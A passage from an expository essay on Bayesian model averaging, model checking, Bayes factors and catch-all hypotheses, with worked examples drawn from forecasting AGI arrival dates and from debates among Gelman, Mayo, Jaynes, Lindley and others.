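$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k} w_k\,P(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$$

where $y_{-i}$ means all the data except observation $i$. For the fair coin with candidates 0.3 and 0.6, a weight of two thirds on 0.6 gives a combined 50% chance of heads, which is exactly right. The table compares the methods when half of all tosses are heads.

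| Method | Weight on 0.6 after 100 tosses | Forecast of heads | Weight on 0.6 after 1,000 tosses | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no updating | 50% | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| Bayes' rule | 99.9% | 60% | Almost 100% | 60% |
| Tempered, rate 0.1 | 66% | 50% | 99.9% | 60% |
| Stacking | 67% | 50% | 67% | 50% |

Yao and colleagues ran a similar test with data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and eight candidates centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the sample grew, Bayesian averaging put all its weight on the candidate centred on 3, while stacking kept a combination of candidates and predicted better at all but the smallest sample sizes. They then added extra copies of the candidate centred on 4. With equal priors on every entry, each copy increased the Bayesian weight on that prediction and made the forecast worse, but stacking was unaffected. A forecaster who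 lists three slightly different trend extrapolations and one model of another kind, all with equal priors, has the same problem.

Stacking is harder to use for AGI dates because it needs a record of predictions and outcomes. AGI has not arrived, so a forecaster could score the models only on intermediate results such as benchmark scores. Yao and colleagues also found stacking unstable in very small samples.

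Weights that work for the next observation can also fail over a longer period. Suppose the forecaster treats the stacking weights as the probabilities that the coin's chance of heads is 0.6 or 0.3 throughout the next 100 tosses. The forecast gives only a 12% chance of getting 45 to 55 heads, when the true chance is 73%. Similarly, good weights for predicting next year's benchmark results might be poor weights for predicting AGI decades ahead.

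### What a weight of 90% means

Suppose two timeline models start with equal weights, and the first gave the observed AI progress a probability of 90% while the second gave it 10%. After updating, the first model has a weight of 90%. It would have the same weight if the probabilities had been 0.9% and 0.1%, because the update depends only on their ratio. If the first model gives a 20% chance of AGI by some date and the second gives 60%, the mixture gives 24% in both cases, even though there is little reason to trust either model in the second case. The weights in Davidson's hyperprior are relative in the same way.

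*Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* has a more extreme example. One hypothesis gives a task a fixed success rate, and under its rival every lower rate is equally likely. If the first $n$ attempts all succeed, the data favour the fixed rate by $n+1$ to 1, whatever that rate is. Nine successes in a row would raise the probability of a fixed 1% rate from 50% to 91%, even though the chance of nine successes at that rate is one in a billion billion.

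*Decision-making under model misspecification* suggests that when every model is wrong, a model's weight can be read as the probability that it is the best approximation on the list, and applies this idea to climate policy. By that interpretation, the forecaster who is 99.9% sure of 0.6 over 0.3 is right that 0.6 is the better approximation, and goes wrong only by using 60% as the chance of heads. A forecaster who reads timeline weights this way can say which model has done best so far, but needs a separate reason to believe its dates. Even the comparison between models is unreliable when one overestimates the speed of progress about as much as another underestimates it, because chance alone can then give either of them a weight near 100%.

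## Testing whether the observations fit the model

Every possible sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, so getting an improbable sequence is not evidence that the coin is biased. Similarly, a detailed enough description of any year in AI research would have a tiny probability under every timeline model. *The error-statistical philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Mayo, 2013) makes the general point that an outcome described in detail can easily have a very small probability without being an anomaly. A model check, which compares the data with the model's predictions to see whether the model fits at all, therefore needs more than the probability of the exact result.

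### Measuring surprise

In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed comparing the probability of what happened with the probabilities of what could have happened instead. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, gives Weaver's formula for the surprise index of outcome $i$:

$$S_i = \frac{\sum_j p_j^2}{p_i}$$

The numerator is the average probability of the outcome that occurs, since an outcome of probability $p_j$ occurs a fraction $p_j$ of the time. If all outcomes are equally probable, as the sequences of coin tosses are, each has an index of 1, however many there are. Cook's contrasting example is the number of legs a randomly chosen person has. Two legs has an index of about 1, and any other number has a high index.

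The index depends on how the observer describes the result. Suppose the observer records only the number of heads in 20 tosses. Ten heads has an index of 0.7, and twenty heads has an index of about 131,000. Twenty heads is therefore extremely surprising as a count, even though it is unsurprising as a sequence. The count is more useful because a biased coin would change it.

The statistician I. J. Good, whose *Shorter Publications List* includes a 1956 paper on the surprise index for the multivariate normal distribution, generalised Weaver's formula. One of his versions uses logarithms:

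$$\log S_i = -\log p_i - H, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which measures how improbable the model's outcomes are on average. The index is positive if the actual outcome was more improbable than this average. Good thought surprise was useful because it makes people check their assumptions. *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) similarly argues, in psychology, that surprise is a sign that a person's working model has broken down.

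### Checking a model before fitting it

George Box's check, from 1980, starts with the prior predictive distribution. This is what a model expects the forecaster to observe, averaged over its prior on the parameters:

$$p(y) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

A forecaster can find it by simulation. Draw a parameter value from the prior, use that value to generate an imaginary data set as large as the real one, and repeat this thousands of times. Then choose a measure $T$, a single number that summarises a data set, such as its average or its largest jump. The share of imaginary data sets that score at least as high as the real one is the tail probability, which statisticians also call a p-value:

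$$\Pr\left(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y)\right)$$

where $y^{\text{rep}}$ is an imaginary data set and $y$ is the real one. If low scores are the worrying ones, the inequality points the other way.

Box also used the predictive probability itself as a general-purpose measure. The forecaster adds up the probabilities of all results that were no more probable under the model than the observed one. If the model makes every sequence of coin tosses equally probable, the total is 100% for any observed sequence, so the check detects no problem.

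For the forecaster who allowed doubling times of 6, 7 and 8 months, with a measurement error of half a month, the prior predictive probability of a reading of 3.6 months or lower is about 2.6 in 10 million. Box's measure also counts readings of 10.4 months or higher, which were equally improbable, and gives about 5 in 10 million. Both figures test the prior and the likelihood together, because the simulation uses both.

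### Checking a model after fitting it

Priors are often vague, and a forecaster may care more about whether the fitted model resembles the data. A posterior predictive check follows the same steps but draws the parameters from the posterior:

$$p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid y) = \int p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta$$

The tail probability becomes $\Pr(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y)$. Covington and Miller (2025) call this the most common way to look for faults in a Bayesian model.

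Donald Rubin discussed such checks in a 1984 paper. Andrew Gelman reached the idea a few years later in his doctoral work on image reconstruction, as he recalls in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*. He needed to test a model against the data he had used to fit it, and the usual corrections for this did not suit his model, which did not allow negative brightness anywhere in an image. Rubin, his adviser, pointed out the connection with the 1984 paper. Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern then wrote a general account of the method, which several journals rejected before *Statistica Sinica* published it in 1996.

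Gelman (2011), in *Induction and Deduction in Bayesian Data Analysis*, gives a small example with this series of 20 outcomes:

11000001111100000000

Under the model, each outcome is independent and has the same unknown probability $\theta$ of being a 1, with every value of $\theta$ equally likely at the start. The series has seven 1s and thirteen 0s, so the posterior for $\theta$ is a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 14. Gelman worried that the outcomes were not independent because the 1s and 0s come in long runs, so he counted the switches between 1 and 0 and found three. He then drew values of $\theta$ from the posterior, generated a new series of 20 from each, and counted the switches in those. The fitted model produces about eight switches on average, and the tail probability of a count as unusual as three, in either direction, is 3%.

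The number of 1s would have been a useless measure here. The model's $\theta$ was estimated from that number, so its simulated series have about seven 1s whether or not the observed outcomes are independent.

Gelman's other example is a model that predicted elections to the US Congress. He measured how often a prediction missed by more than 20% of the vote. The fitted model implied misses this large in 0.4% of districts, but they occurred in 2.6% of races without an incumbent and 0.8% of races with one. Both rates were far outside the range of the simulations. The model assumed bell-shaped errors, so it predicted too few large misses. A timeline model that assumes smooth progress could plausibly have the same fault.

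### Using the data twice

One weakness of a posterior check is that the data shift the model's predictions towards themselves before the forecaster compares the two. Suppose a forecaster's prior for the doubling time is a bell curve centred on 12 months with a standard deviation of 2 months. The measurement error is half a month, and the measured doubling time is 3.6 months.

Before the reading of 3.6 months, the model gave a result that low a probability of about 2 in 100,000. Updating on the reading moves the centre of the posterior to 4.1 months, and under the fitted model a repeat measurement would be 3.6 months or lower 24% of the time. The prior check therefore shows a serious conflict, while the posterior check shows none.

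No reading of fast progress could fail this posterior check at the usual 5% threshold, because even a reading of zero, which would mean infinitely fast progress, has a posterior tail probability of 16%. A calibrated test would give a correct model a tail probability below 5% in 5% of cases, and likewise for other thresholds. Posterior checks usually produce small values less often than that, so statisticians call them conservative. They raise fewer false alarms than the threshold suggests, but they also miss real faults.

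This example is extreme because the model is fitted to a single reading, which is also the measure. The problem is much smaller when the measure is something the parameters cannot adapt to, like the switches in Gelman's series. A forecaster can also avoid it by checking the fitted model against data not used to fit it. For a timeline model, the natural choice is results that came out after the model was published.

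Gelman and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland argued by email over a case in which a prior check failed badly and a posterior check passed. Greenland compared the posterior check to scoring a classifier on its own training data, which makes the classifier look much more accurate than it is. He said that such a bad failure of the prior check would make him suspect that someone had recorded the old or new data wrongly by orders of magnitude, and that he would refuse to combine the two until he knew whether this had happened. Gelman replied that the posterior tail probability is a valid probability statement about replicated data, and that he has no interest in a procedure that rejects true models exactly 5% of the time. He had earlier called the case in which the model is true "relatively uninteresting". He also pointed out that a model with a poor prior can still predict well where it has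 plenty of data.

Both arguments apply to the forecaster who expected 12 months. The fitted model may well predict the next reading of the doubling time. But the beliefs that led the forecaster to expect 12 months probably also influenced other parts of the timeline, such as how much AI will speed up research, and the observed reading has not corrected those. Greenland suggested always reporting a prior check or a recalibrated check next to the posterior check, which would alert the forecaster to this problem.

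### One arrival date, several verdicts

Davidson's semi-informative prior shows how much a check can depend on the measure. In the calendar-year version, each year from 1956 is a trial and the first had a 1 in 300 chance of producing AGI. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2027, the 72nd trial. After $n$ failures, the chance of success within the next $k$ trials is $k/(299+n+k)$, which gives:

| Measure | Calculation | Probability |
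|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2027, counting from 1956 | 72/371 | 19% |
| AGI by the end of 2027, given none before 2021 | 7/371 | 1.9% |
| AGI in 2026 or 2027, given none before 2026 | 2/371 | 0.5% |

A probability of 19% gives no reason to doubt the prior. Nor does the figure of 0.5%, because every two-year window has a low probability under this prior. The highest was 0.7%, for 1956 and 1957. A forecaster who rejects the prior if AGI arrives in a window with a probability below 1% will reject it no matter when AGI arrives, even if the prior is right. This is the same mistake as rejecting the hypothesis that a coin is fair because the exact sequence of tosses was improbable. Weaver's index for arrival in the 72nd year is about 0.5, so that year was roughly twice as probable as the year of arrival is on average.

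The measure that counts from 1956 has the opposite fault. Almost any arrival date passes it, because the prior spreads its probability over so many centuries. With a 5% cutoff for the tail probability, AGI would be suspiciously early only if it had arrived by the end of 1970, and suspiciously late only if it had still not arrived by the end of 7636.

Counting from 2021, when Davidson published the report, is the fairest of the three measures. A forecaster who chose it at the time, with a 5% threshold, would reject the prior if AGI arrived by the end of 2039, and would have a 5% risk of doing so wrongly. The 1.9% for an arrival in 2027 would still be only modest evidence against the prior. It rises to 4.1% with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the highest Davidson considered reasonable. AGI also arrives only once, so there will be no second date to show whether the first was a fluke. Repeated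 intermediate results can provide a much stronger test of a model, if the model gives probabilities for them.

### Fixing the measure in advance

If AGI arrived in 2027, a critic of the prior could quote 0.5% and a defender could quote 19%. Both numbers are correct, so the verdict on the prior would depend on the choice of measure. Choosing the measure before the result is known prevents either side from picking the one that suits it.

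Kruschke shows that a poorly chosen measure can miss a wrong model or reject a right one. He first tested a straight line against slightly curved artificial data with some outliers. A measure that compared the two ends of the data with the middle had a tail probability of 11.6%, so the test did not detect a curve that he could see by eye. He then fitted the right kind of model and looked for something wrong with it. The outliers seemed to him to have a twist, which he called "torsion", and he built a measure to capture it. Its tail probability was 3.2%, so by the usual standard he should have rejected the model that had produced the data.

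Someone who tries enough measures will nearly always find one that the model fails, even if the model is correct. With 20 independent measures and a 5% threshold, the chance that a correct model fails at least one is 64%. Looking at graphs does not avoid the problem. Mayo notes that the choice of what to plot already implies the kind of fault the analyst can find.

Gelman and Shalizi recommend choosing a measure that would detect errors that could spoil the particular inference being made. Showing only that the model is false achieves little, because almost any model will fail some test given enough data. For a forecast of AGI dates, an error in the long-run growth of capability matters far more than one in the month-to-month scatter of benchmark scores. A forecaster could therefore write down in advance, for example, the time horizon they expect at the end of each year and the range that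 would count as a failure.

Passing a test is informative only if a bad model would probably have failed it. Mayo calls such a test severe. By that standard, the absence of AGI up to 2020 was only a weak test of Davidson's prior.

### Can a model fail without a rival?

If the forecaster fixed the measure in advance and the tail probability is tiny, Gelman and Shalizi hold that the forecaster can reject the model even when no better one is available. They adopt what the statisticians David Cox and David Hinkley called pure significance testing, which compares a model's implications directly with the data. Gelman and Shalizi consider this step separate from Bayesian updating. In their view, the researcher uses Bayes' rule to work out the consequences of the assumptions, and then has to judge whether those consequences resemble the world.

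Gelman and Shalizi give an example from Gelman's work with Gary King on the redrawing of US electoral districts. The researchers compared the partisan bias of state legislatures before and after elections, and at first assumed that redistricting shifted the bias by a constant amount. Graphs showed instead that earlier bias predicted later bias much better in states that had not redrawn their districts than in states that had. A new model that allowed for this difference led to a different conclusion, that redistricting mainly reduced partisan bias, whichever party had benefited from it. Gelman and Shalizi stress that the researchers rejected the first model before they had specified the second.

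Mayo accepts testing a model without a rival model, but warns that a small tail probability shows only that something in the prior or the likelihood is wrong, not what. She considers it a fallacy to treat that result as support for whichever replacement the researcher thinks of next. Her example is a standard test for dependence between successive errors. Researchers who get a positive result often adopt one particular form of dependence, although the test had little ability to distinguish it from other forms. Likewise, a reading of 3.6 months could lead a forecaster to adopt an accelerating trend when the fault was in the assumed measurement error. Mayo recommends listing all of a model's assumptions and testing them in a sensible order, with the likelihood before the prior.

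In *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* (2013), Gelman and Shalizi concede that Mayo has found a gap. They have no general rule for deciding when a discrepancy is large enough to matter or what to do about it, and they say they still struggle with this in applied work.

### Jaynes and the need for an alternative

The physicist E. T. Jaynes took the opposite position in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). He argued that data, however improbable under a hypothesis, count against it only if some alternative makes them more probable, and only to the extent that the alternative was already plausible.

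This explains why the coin sequence doesn't count against the fair coin. For any sequence, there is a hypothesis that this exact sequence was bound to occur, which Jaynes called the "sure thing" hypothesis. It makes the observed sequence about a million times more likely than the fair coin does. But there are about a million such hypotheses, one for each possible sequence, and before the tosses there was no reason to favour any of them. Each therefore had a prior of at most about one in a million, which cancels the advantage.

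Jaynes also showed how extreme data can revive hypotheses that people have dismissed. He discussed a telepathy experiment in which a woman guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly, nearly 26 standard deviations above the 7,420 expected by chance. Jaynes had started with a very low probability for trickery or faulty records, but a still lower one for telepathy, and trickery would explain the scores just as well. The experiment therefore mostly raised the probability of trickery or error, and it did not persuade him that she was telepathic.

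The same thing can happen to the forecaster with the short list of doubling times. Suppose that, before the reading, there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the measurement was broken, and that a broken measurement was equally likely to give any reading between 0 and 20 months. After an ordinary reading of 6.8 months, the chance that it is broken falls to about 1 in 7,000, and the forecaster can ignore it. After a reading of 3.6 months, the chance rises to 95%. A forecaster who had also listed faster doubling times would divide that 95% between a broken measurement and faster progress, according to their priors.

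Gelman counts Jaynes as an influence because Jaynes taught that researchers learn most when a model fails to fit. In a blog exchange, Mayo asked how Gelman's willingness to reject a model with a significance test was consistent with following Jaynes (*Gelman's response to my comment on Jaynes*, 2013). The question is fair because Gelman and Jaynes both value misfit but disagree about what it proves.

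The LessWrong essay *Bayes' Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing* defends Jaynes's side with a practical argument. It cites Richards Heuer, who wrote a handbook on reasoning for the CIA. Heuer found that asking analysts to state their assumptions worked poorly, because they insisted that their conclusions followed directly from the data. Asking them to compare their conclusions with other possibilities revealed their assumptions. One commenter objected that the most important hypotheses are sometimes ones nobody can state yet.

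A reader commenting on Gelman's *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)* suggested a way to reconcile the two positions. The reader proposed that someone who rejects a model after a check is really judging that the fit is so bad that a much better model must be easy to find. The check would then be a shortcut for a Bayesian comparison that nobody has carried out in full. Gelman replied that this might be a fruitful way to see it, but that he does not assign probabilities to the models.

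The reader's account fits the examples well. A reading of 3.6 months counts against the model because plausible alternatives, including faster progress and faulty measurement, made it thousands of times more probable than the model did. A particular sequence of tosses doesn't count against the model because no plausible alternative made it that much more probable. *Why checking model assumptions using null hypothesis significance tests does not suffice* (Tijmstra, 2018) likewise argues that a test of an assumption needs to be combined with a judgement of how plausible the assumption was beforehand.

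### Making the check Bayesian

Kruschke agrees that researchers should look for misfit, but he thinks the tail probability adds little. A small value only confirms that the model is not exactly true, which everyone already knew, and a large value may mean only that the measure was badly chosen. He would turn the suspected fault into a new parameter and estimate it. This worked for his curved data and also guards against far-fetched faults like torsion. A sceptical reader would put most of the prior for a torsion parameter near zero, and data without torsion would be unlikely to move the estimate away from zero.

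In Kruschke's view, even noticing a pattern in a graph may be Bayesian, since some theories of perception describe the mind as weighing possible patterns in the light of experience. Gelman and Shalizi, who found this interesting, imagined programming an AI system to analyse data in their way. They could see how it would fit models, and perhaps how it would extend them, but were less sure how it could check them without a "homunculus" inside to compare the real data with the simulated data.

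Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, also accept model checking but still treat comparing hypotheses as central to statistics. Their humble Bayesian calculates how strongly the data support each hypothesis, then asks whether the models are good enough for the result to be informative about the real world. They object to Gelman and Shalizi's description of priors as devices for stabilising estimates. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge that this objection has force, since someone who never treats a prior as a real claim about probabilities learns less when its predictions fail.

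### Bayes factors

The standard tool for comparing two models is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that they gave to the same data:

$$B_{12} = \frac{p(y \mid M_1)}{p(y \mid M_2)} = \frac{\int p(y \mid \theta_1, M_1)\,p(\theta_1 \mid M_1)\,d\theta_1}{\int p(y \mid \theta_2, M_2)\,p(\theta_2 \mid M_2)\,d\theta_2}$$

The posterior odds between two models are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. If AGI arrived in 2026 or 2027, which the 1/300 prior gave a 0.54% chance, the odds would shift by a factor of 37 toward a model that had given it a 20% chance. The low probability, meaningless on its own, becomes strong evidence against the prior once there is a specific rival to compare it with. But the rival's prediction must predate the outcome, or the rival resembles the sure-thing hypothesis.

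Each probability in the ratio is an average over the model's whole prior, so Bayes factors are sensitive to priors that hardly affect anything else. Suppose the doubling time is constant in one model, and in another it changes by an unknown number of months each year, with a bell-curve prior centred on zero. The change estimated from the data is a fall of 0.3 months a year, with a standard error of 0.1.

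| Standard deviation of the prior for the change | Bayes factor | Estimated change (months a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month a year | 8.6 to 1 for a changing pace | −0.30 |
| 10 months a year | 1.1 to 1 for a constant pace | −0.30 |
| 100 months a year | 11 to 1 for a constant pace | −0.30 |

The estimate is the same to two decimal places in every row because the data far outweigh the prior. But a wider prior puts more probability on very large changes that the data rule out, which lowers the model's average likelihood. Each tenfold widening divides that average by roughly ten. Gelman gives the same warning about widening a prior's standard deviation from 100 to 1,000. A forecaster who picks a very wide prior to seem open-minded can produce strong evidence for a constant pace just by doing so.

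Under the constant model, the tail probability for an estimate at least this far from zero is 0.27%, whichever prior the other model has. Statisticians call this kind of conflict between a small tail probability and a Bayes factor in the model's favour the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Many take it to show that tail probabilities exaggerate the evidence against a model. According to *Bickel’s defense of significance testing on the basis of Bayesian model checking* (2021), the statistician David Bickel argues instead that if a Bayesian analysis gave such a small tail probability little chance of occurring, the conflict may mean that the analysis itself needs revising.

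The last row of the table supports Bickel. Under the changing-pace model with a standard deviation of 100, an estimate as close to zero as 0.3 had only a 0.24% chance. The result was very unlikely under both models, so odds of 11 to 1 between them are weak evidence about whether the pace is constant.

### What the dispute changes in practice

All these authors would examine the misfit, and nearly all would respond by building a larger model. Given the estimated change of −0.3 months a year, Gelman and Shalizi would add the change to the model and forecast from the estimate. They would not calculate the probability that the pace is constant. Kruschke would do much the same, but without first computing a tail probability. Morey and colleagues would also want to know how strongly the data favour a changing pace, so they would have to defend a particular prior for the change.

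Gelman and Shalizi prefer to expand a model even when they already have two rival theories. They discuss a study of voters in Norway and Sweden that compared the theory that people choose the party closest to their own views with the theory that they choose a party that leans strongly in their direction. Gelman and Shalizi would fit a model in which voters do some of both, rather than assign one theory a probability of 40% and the other 60%.

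A forecaster can join a steady trend and an accelerating one in a single larger model, since one extra parameter connects them. This is much harder for a semi-informative prior and a simulation of AI research, which have almost no parameters in common. A forecaster who wants to combine those two has to weight them, and a Bayes factor is more useful there, provided that somebody actually believes the priors inside each model.

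The disagreement matters most in practice when every listed model fails and nobody can write down a better one. Gelman and Shalizi would then stop trusting the models' forecasts. A forecaster who follows Jaynes needs an alternative before giving up on the list. The only one available is the catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed models is right, so the forecaster must decide how probable the data would be under that hypothesis.

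## The hypothesis that none of the listed models is right

Bayes' rule has no step for adding a hypothesis. If the listed hypotheses share all the probability, a theory that somebody thinks of later has probability zero and stays there, like a doubling time missing from the forecaster's list. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who had never considered general relativity and so had reserved no probability for it.

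Real scientists, unlike a hypothetical ideally rational person, don't already have a probability for every possible theory, so they can encounter theories that are new to them. It is more practical for them to reserve some probability for the catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed models is right.

### "Something else"

In a 1962 discussion, which Mayo's blog reproduces under the title *The “catch-all” factor*, the statistician Leonard Savage said that anyone can complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else" at the bottom. Asking for the melting point of californium, for example, assumes that the metal melts, when it might turn straight into gas or soften gradually like glass. Savage thought that "something else" would usually have a very small probability, but admitted that the probability of particular data under that hypothesis would be vague.

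George Barnard thought this vagueness was fatal. What is the probability that a penny comes up heads, he asked, given "something else"? The catch-all $C$ is a mixture of all the unlisted theories $T_k$, so its likelihood is an average of theirs:

$$P(E \mid C) = \sum_k P(T_k \mid C)\,P(E \mid T_k)$$

Nobody can write down the theories in this sum or their weights. Even a catch-all that is easy to state may predict nothing definite. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* gives the example of the hypothesis that the Earth's rotation fully explains the Sun's apparent motion across the sky. The negation of this hypothesis covers theories that differ on whether nearby stars would appear to shift over the year.

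Dennis Lindley called Barnard's objection a red herring. He said that a posterior only compares the hypotheses people have suggested, and that if somebody has a brilliant new idea tomorrow, "we bring it in". Maurice Bartlett objected that the new idea's prior would then be zero one day and positive the next. Lindley answered that it had always been some small number ε. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance".

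Barnard then imagined testing two pennies against two different lists of alternatives and finding a one-third probability that each was unbiased. Lindley was willing to bet at 2 to 1 in both cases. Barnard replied that this made sense only for someone who knew the truth was on the list. Egon Pearson suggested that people start out knowing their probabilities are conditional but forget this when they reach the answer.

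Lindley was right that the listed hypotheses can still be compared with one another even if the true one is missing, but as Barnard pointed out, the comparison does not determine how much to believe the winner. In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony built a theory of scientific inference that accommodates both points. According to *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016), Shimony gave probabilities to the seriously proposed hypotheses and added a catch-all for the possibility that none of them is true, but advised against giving the catch-all a numerical probability.

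### When unlisted theories can be ignored

Lindley's ε is harmless in some cases and decisive in others. Write $\tau$ for the reserve, the share of probability given to the catch-all, and $x$ for the catch-all's likelihood. The posterior of a listed hypothesis is then

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E \mid H_j) + \tau x}$$

Leaving out $\tau x$ does little harm if it is small compared with the sum before it. A tiny reserve does not guarantee this, because the sum may be even smaller.

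Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, give an example of how badly this can go wrong. An urn holds a million billion balls, and coin flips decided which of 26 theories, A to Z, describes its contents. Theory A has a probability of about 1/2, theory B about 1/4, and so on down to theory Z, with about 1.5 in 100 million. Under A, every ball is marked A except one, which is marked Z. Theories B to Y follow the same pattern with their own letters, and under Z every ball is marked Z.

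After someone draws a Z, Theory Z is almost certain, and the probability of A falls from one half to about 3 in 100 million. A person who had dropped the least likely theories to simplify the calculation would still give A a probability of one half, because the draw was equally improbable under all the remaining theories. That estimate is too high by a factor of about 15 million because it leaves out theories that together had less than one chance in a million.

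Fitelson and Thomason's other case involves a theory nobody had mentioned. Suppose every photograph from space had shown the Earth as a tetrahedron. We would reject the round-Earth theory even if its prior had been 0.999999, but a calculation that left out the tetrahedron theory would still make a round Earth look almost certain.

They conclude that it is safe to ignore very implausible or unknown theories only if it is certain that no such theory would make the evidence very probable, or if at least one theory already in the calculation makes the evidence reasonably probable. They suspect that in many episodes in the history of science, neither condition held. Neither holds for the forecaster who listed doubling times of 6, 7 and 8 months and then measured 3.6.

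### Splitting the catch-all

Wenmackers and Romeijn turned Shimony's idea into a procedure they call open-minded Bayesianism. In their example, a food inspector tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses about whether the kitchen follows the hygiene rules. If it does, each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20%. She gives the hypotheses equal weight and tests five dishes. All five test positive, and it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated.

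A hypothesis here is anything that gives a probability to every possible series of test results. The inspector's list contains two hypotheses, and the catch-all is the set of all the others. Before the tests, the catch-all has a positive prior $\tau$, whose value Wenmackers and Romeijn leave open. They also leave $x$ open, since the catch-all contains some hypotheses that make five positives certain and others that make them impossible.

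Because $\tau$ and $x$ have no definite values, neither do the posteriors after the tests. Suppose, for example, that the reserve was 1%. After five positives, the catch-all's posterior could be anywhere from zero to 98%, depending on $x$. If all five tests had been negative, it could not have exceeded 1.6%, because that result has a 95% chance if the kitchen is clean. This is an example of Fitelson and Thomason's second condition. In both cases, however, $\tau$ and $x$ cancel when the inspector compares two listed hypotheses. After five positives, a dirty kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as a clean one.

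**When a new hypothesis arrives.** The inspector splits the catch-all into the contamination hypothesis and a smaller catch-all. She takes a prior for contamination out of the reserve, as though she had thought of it before the tests, and applies Bayes' rule to the longer list. Let $q$ be the resulting posterior for contamination, on the supposition that the truth is on the new list. Each old hypothesis then changes by the same factor:

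$$P_{\text{new}}(H_i \mid E) = (1-q)\,P_{\text{old}}(H_i \mid E)$$

This is the update rule that Wenmackers and Romeijn add to Bayes' rule. It gives the new hypothesis some probability and keeps the ratios among the old hypotheses' probabilities the same. The table shows the result for two priors on contamination, each given as a share of the probability on the new list.

| Hypothesis | Chance of five positives | Posterior before contamination is listed | Posterior with a prior of 1/3 on contamination | Posterior with a prior of 1/1000 |
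|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean kitchen | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Dirty kitchen | 0.00032 | 0.9999997 | 0.03% | 14% |
| Contaminated strips | 1 | – | 99.97% | 86% |

The ratio of dirty to clean is 3.2 million to 1 in every column. With equal priors, contamination is 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen, which had seemed certain. Contamination remains more probable unless its prior was below about 1 in 6,250.

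Between discoveries, the inspector can ignore the catch-all and reason like any other Bayesian, as long as she remembers that all her probabilities assume one of the listed hypotheses is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation in exchange for leaving room for new theories. Their procedure doesn't tell her when to start looking for a new hypothesis, but the low likelihoods in the second column might prompt her to, much as a failed model check would.

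### Credit for evidence already seen

When the inspector thought of contamination, the five results she already had persuaded her of it without further tests. Scientists often reason this way. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit was strong evidence for general relativity, even though astronomers had known about the anomaly for decades. But the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that standard Bayesianism has trouble explaining this. Evidence supports a theory $T$ by raising its probability, but once a fact $E$ is known, $P(E)=1$ and $P(T \mid E)=P(T)$, so $E$ can no longer support $T$.

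Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a backdated prior. The inspector estimates how probable contamination would have seemed before the tests, then updates fully on the old results.

The danger is that she invented the hypothesis, and perhaps chose its prior, because of those same results. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that a hypothesis tailored to the data can get a substantial posterior from a very small prior. Suppose that a process produces a 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise a 0, and that a typical run of ten outcomes contains nine 1s. The true hypothesis gives that exact run a probability of about 4%. One of Jaynes's "sure thing" hypotheses, written afterwards to match the run, gives it 100%. A prior of 1 in 200 is then enough to give the "sure thing" hypothesis a posterior of more than 10%. After a hundred outcomes with ninety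 1s, a prior of one in a million billion would be enough.

The inspector must therefore be able to defend the backdated prior without mentioning her results. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using base rates where they exist. For instance, a manufacturer might know how often a batch of strips is contaminated, and that figure doesn't depend on what happened in this restaurant. A hypothesis with many details copied from the data has no such base rate, and like a "sure thing" hypothesis it deserves a tiny prior.

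### Does the open-minded Bayesian reach the truth?

If an ordinary Bayesian's list of hypotheses includes the true one, their predictions will, with probability 1, approach the true probabilities as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that an open-minded Bayesian has the same guarantee once the true hypothesis is on the list, provided that only finitely many new hypotheses ever arrive. If new ones keep coming, the guarantee can fail.

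Their main counterexample uses a fair coin. The true hypothesis is already on the list, and the catch-all has a fixed reserve of probability, say one eighth. The first new hypothesis gets half of this reserve, the second gets a quarter of it, and so on, so the reserve never runs out. Each new hypothesis fits all past tosses perfectly and then makes one biased prediction, such as a 90% chance of heads on the next toss. After that, it gives heads and tails equal chances.

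The tenth newcomer's prior is only 1 in 8,192. But suppose it arrives 20 tosses after the ninth. Every other hypothesis has given those 20 tosses a probability of less than 1 in 500,000, while the newcomer gives them 1. Its posterior is therefore at least 98%, and the forecast for the next toss is close to 90% heads. This can happen repeatedly if each newcomer arrives late enough that the likelihoods of the other hypotheses have become very small. The predictions then never settle at 50%, even though the true hypothesis has been on the list all along.

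The philosopher John Earman had feared that later theories would have to share an ever smaller reserve of probability until they had no real chance. Sterkenburg and de Heide's example shows that later theories can instead gain too much probability if they get credit for data their inventors had already seen.

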